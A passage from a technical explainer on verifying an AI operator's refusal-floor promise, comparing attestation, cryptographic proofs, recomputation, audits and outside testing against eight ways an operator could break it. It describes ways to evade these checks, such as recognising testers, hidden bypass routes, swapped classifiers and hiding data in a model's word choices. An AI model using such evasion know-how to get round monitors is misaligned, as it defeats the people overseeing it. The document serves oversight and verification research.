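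A valid fingerprint shows that the promised model processed the text, but another model could have written it. An operator could use an unrestricted model to answer a dangerous question, then run the promised model over the finished answer and save a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as a limitation of all such fingerprints. It would be serious for a refusal floor. Token-DiFR addresses it by checking how each word was chosen. A safety classifier doesn't have this problem, since the verifier can calculate the classifier's score directly from the request.

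### Opening random parts of a calculation

Both of these methods require the verifier to run the whole model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier checks only a few steps. The operator commits to the weights in advance and, for each answer, to all the intermediate values. The verifier then picks a random path from an output back to the input, with one value in each layer. For each value on the path, the operator opens the weights and earlier values that produced it, and the verifier repeats that small calculation.

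Committing to the values took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds to produce a full proof with zkLLM. But this method gives a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness. The check detects an operator that runs a substantially different model and commits honestly to that model's values, but it may miss one that invents values to support a false answer.

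Such an operator could alter a single value in a layer of 4,096. A random path would include that value about once in 4,096 attempts, so a 95% chance of catching it would take about 12,300 paths. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging values for Llama-2-7B and none succeeded, but they leave full protection for language models as an open problem. Their suggestion that the guarantee extends to classifiers with two possible outputs, such as our block-or-pass filter, seems doubtful, because one altered value near the end of the calculation could reverse the decision. The openings also reveal weights and intermediate values, so an operator that wants to keep its model secret would have to limit the number of checks.

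In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) organise the commitments to suit the multi-dimensional arrays in a language model. The verifier checks the layers that matter most to the output and doesn't need a GPU. They report up to 48% better robustness to targeted attacks than the best earlier method. Their scheme needs a trusted setup, and its chance of catching a false answer depends on how the verifier chooses which layers to check, because an operator who can predict the choice can tamper with the other layers.

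CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the software company LambdaClass, uses a shortcut called Freivalds' method to check the model's large multiplications. Suppose a layer receives the inputs 5 and 6. Its first pair of weights, 1 and 2, gives 17, and its second pair, 3 and 4, gives 39.

1. Before the audit, the verifier picks two secret numbers, say 2 and 3, and uses them to combine the pairs of weights. This gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11 and 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 16.
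2. The operator claims the results 17 and 39.
3. The verifier checks that 11 × 5 + 16 × 6 equals 2 × 17 + 3 × 39. Both are 151.

If the operator claimed 18 instead of 17, the second total would be 153 instead of 151. The verifier has to keep its numbers secret because an operator that knew them could claim 20 and 37, which also give 151. In a real model, the shortcut replaces millions of multiplications with a few thousand.

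The method checks these multiplications exactly, but CommitLLM can check the attention calculation only approximately because of GPU rounding. LambdaClass' *CommitLLM* describes the software as still under development. The software adds 12% to 14% to the time it takes to generate a reply, not counting the larger delay from completing the commitments, which the prototype must currently finish before it can move on.

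The figures below come from each scheme's developers, except for zkLLM's times, which Anchuri and colleagues measured. The tests used different models and machines, so only large differences between the figures mean much.

| Scheme | Extra work for the operator | Work for the verifier | Does the verifier need the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | None | One pass of the model over the text | Yes |
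| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms per token | 81 ms | Yes |
| Random paths | 5.8 ms to commit | 12 ms | No, but the openings reveal some |
| TensorCommitments | 0.97% of the model's running time | 0.12% of the running time | Yes |
| CommitLLM | 12% to 14%, plus completing the commitments | 1.3 ms per token for a routine check | Yes, to prepare the secret check |
| zkLLM | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds | No |

### Anthropic's internal checks

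Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in an update dated 19 October 2026, describes a working prototype that runs on the company's live traffic and tests whether outputs came from the expected weights. While building it, Anthropic started signing all its internal token traffic. This has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch".

Anthropic also renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification". It explained that it wanted high assurance that the stream of tokens is intact, and that it could achieve this in several ways. The new name is more accurate because the system may not produce proofs.

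This is internal assurance, because Anthropic controls the weights, the signing keys and the records, and decides what counts as a match. The project belongs to its security programme, and an operator has its own good reasons to want such checks. For example, Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, note that recomputation can help detect messages hidden in a model's output. The glitch is evidence that the system can find a fault. But the public roadmap doesn't give the share of production traffic checked or the smallest change the prototype can detect, so outsiders can't estimate what it would miss.

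For outsiders to rely on it, Anthropic would have to open several things:

- a public commitment to the weights of each model and classifier in use
- signed commitments to its replies, in a log with independent witnesses
- access for an independent party to choose the sample and recompute it
- the tolerance, the share of traffic covered and every failure

Publishing only the key for checking signatures would achieve little, because a valid signature shows that a machine with Anthropic's signing key handled the text but doesn't show which model wrote it.

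The records would also have to cover the filters. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, but the replies still came from Anthropic's models, so a check on the chatbot's weights alone could have passed the whole time.

### Who can recompute with secret weights

Outsiders can't use Token-DiFR or TOPLOC on a closed model, so the operator has to give somebody access. An auditor could recompute answers on the operator's premises, using a machine the auditor controls. METR's current terms at Anthropic would not allow this, because recomputing a random sample of real traffic requires customer data and model architecture, and the terms exclude both. A regulator could hold copies of the weights instead, but a single office with every leading company's models would be an obvious target for thieves.

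A trusted execution environment, a kind of sealed machine, may be the best compromise. It could hold the weights, recompute the sampled records and release only the number of matches and failures, so nobody would have to read the requests. For customers with zero data retention, it could recompute the records before the operator deleted the text. If it checked one request in 1,000, the operator could place it in an independent data centre without moving the rest of its service.

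As with attestation, the largest models may be too big for this, but a small classifier would fit easily. The AFTUNE system spot-checks recorded calculations inside a trusted execution environment, and *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* puts its overhead at 14% to 83%.

CommitLLM's shortcut was designed for public weights, but it might also work for private ones. An auditor could prepare the secret check at the operator's offices and take that away instead of the model. The operator would still have to reveal some internal values at each audit.

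*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an audit that doesn't reveal the model's weights to anyone outside the company. The operator publishes a hash of its model and logs about 1 kilobyte per token. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, receives a reply, then immediately reveals its identity and demands a proof that the reply is genuine. These proofs take a lot of computation, but the operator has to produce them for only a few requests. Because the auditor tests only its own requests, it would miss a filter that was turned off for someone else.

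If the operator and a recomputing machine disagree, a judge can settle the dispute by checking a single step instead of repeating the whole calculation. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for two servers, at least one of them honest. The servers compare their intermediate results at the halfway point, then keep halving the part where they disagree until one step remains for the judge to check. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. Both servers have to round identically, or the search could end at a harmless rounding difference.

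Recomputation can't find requests that the operator never logged. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes sensors that measure a data centre's power use. These measurements might reveal a large amount of unrecorded work, but they would be unlikely to reveal a few thousand requests that had skipped a small classifier.

### Publishing the hash now and the model later

An operator could also publish a hash of a model's weights when it releases the model, then publish the weights years later. Anyone could then check the weights against the hash, recompute old replies and repeat the safety tests the operator reported. The operator would need to commit to the complete test records at the start, including any bad results, and publish the software and settings needed to repeat the tests.

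The main risk is that the weights are still dangerous when they become public. The operator could set a condition for release in advance, such as waiting until openly available models match the old model on every dangerous capability the operator tracks. An independent escrow agent should hold a copy of the weights from the beginning, since an operator that had cheated would have a strong reason to get rid of its own.

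The delay weakens deterrence somewhat. At a discount rate of 10%, a $50 million loss in two years is worth about $41 million today. Deterring an operator with $5 million to gain would therefore require at least a 12% chance of detection, up from 10% without the delay.

Some evidence may also be gone by then. Users would have to keep their conversations and the signatures, and the operator may have deleted its own copies for good privacy reasons. Safety tests are easier to keep because they needn't contain anyone's private data.

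Delayed publication is less suitable for the classifier in the running example. Later versions would probably resemble it, so attackers could practise on the old version before attacking the current one. An operator that kept refining the same classifier might never be able to publish old versions safely, and would then have to let an auditor recompute the old scores in private.

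## One refusal promise tested against eight ways to break it

Suppose the operator's full promise in the running example is that, from 1 January, the classifier with the published hash will screen every request to the public chatbot, except those from a stated number of exempt customers, and that t will never exceed 0.7. The operator could break this promise, or keep it without protecting anyone, in eight ways. The table compares how the six methods of checking would deal with each.

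"Caught" means the method would expose the failure in the requests or settings it checks, as long as the people and equipment it always relies on are sound. "If" introduces a further assumption the method needs.

| Failure | Outside testing | Inside audit | Attestation | Range proof with log | Proof of inference | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator raises the cut-off above 0.7 | If testers know which questions score just over 0.7 | If the records are complete | Caught | If the filter uses the logged value | If the proof includes the comparison with t | Caught |
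| It secretly swaps the classifier | If the new one scores the test questions lower | If the auditor rescores logged requests | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| It retrains the classifier so that the same cut-off blocks less | If testers repeat old questions | If the auditor compares both versions | Missed | Missed | If the operator proves scores on an auditor's questions | If the verifier runs both versions |
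| It lets chosen customers bypass the filter | If a tester can use their route | If the auditor finds every route | If somebody on that route reports missing attestations | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| It recognises testers and treats them more strictly | If some testers pass for ordinary users | If the auditor samples ordinary traffic | If every attestation includes the logged commitment to t | Missed | If testers can demand proofs of refusals | If the sample includes testers' requests |
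| The filter runs but misses harmful requests | If the questions resemble real misuse | If people read requests that got through | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The public limit is too loose to matter | If somebody has set an acceptable answer rate | If the auditor may judge the limit | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The operator withdraws or redefines the promise | Missed | If the auditor compares old and new texts | If the changed term is in the public code | Caught | Missed | Missed |

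Only six of the 48 entries are "Caught" without conditions. Inside audit is the only method with no outright misses, but its results always depend on what the auditor can see or is free to judge.

None of the four technical methods detects a weak filter or a loose limit, because recognising either one requires a judgement about harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about treaties. Even if inspectors could confirm that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, somebody would still have to judge whether that limit dealt with the risk.

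### The contested entries

A tester with an ordinary account can't see t, but the filter's mistakes make it possible to show from outside that t has passed 0.7. Classifiers sometimes give harmless questions high scores, as Jev did when it scored the judo question at 0.88. An auditor with access to the classifier could look for harmless questions that score 0.71 or 0.72. These may not be rare, since about 7% of the safe prompts in the Jev study scored between 0.50 and 0.765.

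As long as the operator keeps its promise, the filter will block these questions. If one gets through, the chatbot will probably answer it, because the question is harmless. Testers could ask one every hour without attracting attention, and they would probably have caught the six hours on 14 March when t was 0.74.

As with any outside test, an answer wouldn't show what had changed. Camargo (2026) proves a general version of this limit in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. If an operator steers a model's word choices with a hidden layer of software, a different model without that layer could produce exactly the same pattern of replies. For this promise, a raised t, a swapped classifier and a bypass are all breaches, so the testers could report a breach without knowing which kind it was.

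Retraining is harder to catch because the operator can do it openly. The operator announces an upgrade and publishes the new hash, and the attestations and range proofs remain valid even if the new classifier scores every request 0.15 lower. To detect the change, someone has to compare the two versions on the same requests.

An auditor can do this directly, and cryptography may eventually help. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that proves that a committed model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs an auditor chose. The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. Proving the parts of the calculation that the system covers took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token text. An operator might use a similar proof to show that its new classifier still blocks nine of ten dangerous requests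 at 0.7.

Attestation alone doesn't stop an operator from treating testers differently. An operator could run two attested machines, one with t at 0.3 for accounts it suspects of testing and one with t at 0.7 for everybody else. Both would produce valid attestations, and the limit would hold for every user, but testers would measure a different refusal rate from the one ordinary users get. To expose this, the attested program can include the operator's current logged commitment to t in each attestation. The log should contain only one commitment for each hour, so a second machine with a different t couldn't include a valid one.

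If the chatbot recognises a test and refuses more often than it does in ordinary use, the filter's scores and cut-off will still be correct. Only test questions well disguised as ordinary ones would reveal the difference in refusals.

"Caught" in the last row means only that the public would notice. A log would reveal that the operator had changed its limit to 0.9, but would not prevent the change.

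### What each method demands

| Method | Whom outsiders must trust | What stays secret | Traffic covered | Cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Testers and graders | Everything except the replies | The testers' own requests | Low: a few hundred questions and people to grade the replies | In use |
| Inside audit | The auditor | Whatever the published report omits | Samples from every route the auditor finds | $300,000 to several million dollars a year for a broad audit | Limited audits in use |
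| Attestation | The chip maker and whoever houses the machine | t and the classifier | Every reply from the attested program | Roughly 8% to 38% more running time, and a larger machine | Usable for a filter, but not for the largest chatbots |
| Range proof with log | The log's witnesses, and the operator to enter the real setting | t | None, only settings | Milliseconds of computing per entry | Components ready, but no known live use for refusal settings |
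| Proof of inference | Reviewers of the proof software | t and, in some systems, the weights | A sample | About 2 cents for a 4,096-token request to a small classifier, as a rough estimate | Research prototypes |
| Recomputation | Whoever holds a copy of the weights | The weights, from everyone else | A random sample of logged requests | One more run of the classifier per sampled request | Prototypes, including one inside Anthropic |

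The audit costs are broad estimates by Brundage and colleagues. In January 2026 they thought audits at their second assurance level could be ready by mid-2026, at the third possibly in early 2027 and at the fourth possibly in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The evaluators who began working inside AI companies this autumn have much less access than the third level requires, so early 2027 now looks optimistic for that level.

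How long proofs take is also uncertain. Xia and colleagues warn that published figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from tests with different hardware, security levels and text lengths. The figures they collected for proofs of inference range from 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion parameters to as much as 0.94 seconds for one with 270 million. The 0.019-second figure is a claim by the company Attestable that nobody has peer-reviewed.

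Verifiers who recompute a model's output may soon need to allow less for rounding errors. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier can reproduce the output exactly, without slowing the service, if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the exact weights and the batch size. This works on NVIDIA hardware as long as the software avoids floating-point atomic functions. An operator could then no longer pass off a small change to the scores as rounding error.

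### A combined scheme

An operator can combine these methods so that one covers what another misses. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the basic link as a hash of the code, included in both the auditor's finding and the attestation.

*VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system with a similar structure, for services that choose which company's AI model should answer each request. The service commits to its secret rules for choosing models and adding hidden instructions, and an independent auditor reads and endorses them. The service then proves in zero knowledge that it followed the rules for each request. The two proofs took 21.92 and 4.24 seconds on average, but users waited only about 4 seconds longer per turn. The auditor decides whether the rules are acceptable, and the system doesn't assess whether a reply is safe.

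For the refusal floor, a combined scheme could work as follows:

1. The operator logs a signed statement of the limit, the classifier's hash, the products covered, the number of exempt customers and the notice it will give before loosening anything. Every hour it also logs a commitment to t with a range proof. Independent witnesses sign the log.
2. The filter runs in a TEE in somebody else's data centre. The program runs only if t matches the logged commitment and an auditor has signed a test result for the classifier's hash. It gives each request that it lets through a numbered, signed pass. The chatbot's servers reject any request without a pass.
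3. Each hour, the operator logs commitments to the filter's scores and decisions. The witnesses then draw a random number that selects one record in 1,000. A second TEE, from a different manufacturer and under the auditor's control, recomputes those scores and deletes the text.
4. Testers with ordinary accounts send dangerous questions, along with harmless ones that score just above 0.7. Each month they reveal 500 of their requests and ask the operator for a proof of inference on each.
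5. The auditor judges how well the classifier withstands current attacks, whether 0.7 is strict enough, whether the exempt customers need their exemptions and whether the list of routes to the chatbot is complete.

Recomputing scores and demanding proofs of inference are backups in case somebody extracts a signing key and forges attestations. In a month with 40 million requests, the auditor's machine would recompute the scores for 40,000 of them. The 500 proofs would cost about $10 at the estimated price. If the operator sent 1% of requests to a weaker classifier, there would be a better than 99% chance that the proofs covered at least one of those requests.

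The proofs are the least ready part. Sable gradually reveals the weights, and FlashProve doesn't yet work with classifiers like Llama Guard 3. Until a suitable proof system exists, the auditor could recompute the 500 decisions.

With all the measures in place, an operator that wanted to raise t secretly would have to forge attestations, falsify scores before knowing which ones the auditor would check, and hope that no tester's harmless question got through. A backdoor in the classifier could survive all these checks. Attackers could still find wordings that the classifier scores too low, and the operator could still loosen its limit after giving notice.

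### Emergency changes

On 14 March the engineer had a real problem with many false refusals. Under the combined scheme, setting t to 0.74 would stop the filter program, so no request would have a pass and the chatbot would stop answering. An operator facing an outage would be tempted to route traffic around the filter, which would be much worse than six hours at 0.74. The scheme therefore needs a permitted way to make urgent changes.

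If the operator discovers a new attack, it can make the setting stricter at once by lowering t and logging a new commitment, since any lower value satisfies the limit. Replacing the classifier quickly is harder because the program accepts only versions that an auditor has tested. The operator and the auditor could agree in advance on a secret set of dangerous requests for the TEE to run automatically on each new version. If a new version blocked at least as many as the old one, it could go live provisionally, and the auditor would have a week to review it.

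The promise needs firmer rules for when the operator can loosen its settings. For example, it could allow t to rise to 0.8 in an emergency, for at most 24 hours at a time and three days a year, after two named officers have signed a log entry. The attested program would enforce the ceiling and the time limits. Six hours at 0.74 would then be a recorded exception that everyone had known was possible.

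If the operator announced the exception immediately, attackers would learn when the filter was weakest. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, offers a precedent for a short delay. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that the Certificate Transparency standard lets a log issue a signed promise to include a certificate within a fixed period, the Maximum Merge Delay. Our operator could similarly log a sealed commitment to the emergency entry immediately and reveal the entry within 72 hours. It would have to log a sealed commitment every hour, usually to an empty entry, so that attackers could not tell when there was an emergency.

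During those 72 hours, the range proof would have to allow for both possibilities. An either-or proof could show that t was at most 0.7, or that t was at most 0.8 and the sealed entry declared an emergency, without revealing which. If the operator failed to open the entry on time, verifiers would treat that as a breach. Because of the delay, the public would know at any given moment only that t was at most 0.8, and would learn up to three days later whether it had been within the normal limit.

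Brundage and colleagues propose that audit certificates automatically lose their full status after any material change, but they acknowledge that nobody yet agrees on which changes to an AI system are material. A refusal floor avoids most of that difficulty because the parties can list the changes that count, such as a new hash, limit or route.

### Requests that never reach the filter

The hardest thing to prove is that no traffic bypassed the filter. Suppose two operators give their verifiers identical logs, proofs and attestations, but one keeps a spare server on which a favoured customer can use the chatbot without a filter. A verifier who has only this evidence must reach the same verdict on both operators.

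*TrustBound* (2026) demonstrates the problem for payments made by AI agents. One strict rule it tested required an unbroken sequence of records. The rule gave the right verdict when every payment had gone through the system, but it could also approve a history in which a payment had bypassed it. The paper concludes that inspecting reports can't establish full coverage, so every payment has to be forced through one gate.

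The numbered passes in the combined scheme create such a gate, but only on servers that require them. A gap in the numbers would reveal a deleted record, but not a request that never received a number.

The verifier therefore needs some independent idea of how many records there should be. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) expresses coverage as

C = M / N

where N is the number of records that the verifier expects and M is the number of those that exist. In the audit example, with 40.0 million requests billed and 39.6 million logged, C is 0.99. Even a ratio of 1 doesn't prove that coverage is complete, because N may be too low. Customer bills, for instance, leave out traffic that nobody pays for. Anthropic's unfiltered requests came from contractors, so a comparison with customer bills might have shown full coverage for all eleven months.

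A count from equipment the operator doesn't control would be better. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, who could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the original data. Optical splitters would let each side monitor the other's equipment, so they wouldn't need a processor that both trusted. In the running example, the operator would have to match each selected answer to a pass from the filter.

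With 3,200 random challenges, the verifier would have a 96% chance of finding a problem that affected 0.1% of records. For our operator, 0.1% is 40,000 requests a month. If one customer had sent 100 unfiltered requests, the verifier would need about 1.2 million challenges for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but they have yet to validate the design. The device also works only if data has no other way out of the building. They estimate that the operator of a very large cluster could hide up to 40 megabits of data a second in the chatbot's choice of words. This is a serious weakness in a treaty between rival states, but it matters less for a refusal floor, which is more likely to fail because of a forgotten or convenient route out than because of an elaborate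 plot to smuggle out dangerous answers.

A device at one data centre would not detect a copy of the chatbot running somewhere else. Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from undeclared work in known ones. Their study covers only operations that use thousands of AI chips for months, whereas a spare server for one customer might need eight chips.

At that scale, people may be the best source of evidence, because the customer and at least one engineer would know about the server. Of the six kinds of verification Baker and colleagues consider, those that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, are closest to ready. The researchers expect states to be able to get around the kinds based on chips, network devices and sensors until research advances considerably. Whistleblowing depends on somebody willing to speak, so it can't provide a figure for coverage.

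### Views on layering and the cost to smaller operators

Published work broadly favours combining methods, though for different reasons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the mechanisms "are not competitors" because they operate at different levels, with attestation protecting the infrastructure and safety evaluations examining the application. *AViD Workshop 2026* says useful assurance will probably require methods that differ in their trust assumptions and in how they fail. Baker and colleagues put more weight on redundancy, arguing that each of their six layers, fully built, could verify compliance by itself, with the others as backup.

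For a refusal floor, having checks that cover different failures matters more than having several that cover the same one. More attestation wouldn't reveal that the classifier was poor at recognising questions about chemistry. Redundant checks do help catch a secret change to t, but only if they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss a breach half the time. All three will miss it one time in eight if they are independent, but they may all miss it half the time if they rely on the same incomplete log.

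Researchers also disagree about which method to rely on most. Xia and colleagues concentrate on proofs because anyone can verify them without trusting a chip maker. Jin and colleagues choose attestation for AI agents that work across many platforms, where they think no auditor has everyone's trust. Brundage and colleagues rely mainly on human auditors because many relevant details are confidential and need expert interpretation. Human judgement is hard to avoid for a refusal floor, since only testing and audit can address a weak filter or a loose limit.

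Audits are also the hardest part for a small operator to afford. Even a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, or 15% to 30% of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups that can't manage even a basic audit might decide not to launch a product. Auditors are scarce too. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on assessing the safety of the most advanced AI for specialist non-profits and government institutes. They suggest that even a small levy on the industry could pay for many more.

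Jin and colleagues are more optimistic about small developers. They argue that attestation benefits honest ones because users who have never heard of a developer can still check that its safeguards ran. Renting the larger machine in their prototype would cost about $140 a month, compared with about $7 for a basic one. The $140 excludes the cost of running the classifier, but a developer that could never pay for an audit could afford it.

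Not every product needs the whole scheme. Balan and colleagues point out that verifying one or two steps is enough for some uses, and that informal uses may not need a fully verifiable system. Small operators could also share costs by using the same filter program, test questions and log witnesses, which an auditor would then have to examine only once.

A small operator that rents its chatbot from a larger company has an advantage in proving that its filter checks every request. The company that runs the model can count every request it receives, and could reject any that arrived without a pass from the filter. An operator that runs its own model has no outside company to do this. In Yao and colleagues' system, model providers already sign a certificate for each request and reply, which takes about 4 milliseconds. The arrangement still depends on the provider's honesty, and Yao and colleagues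 assume that providers don't collude with the service that sends them requests.
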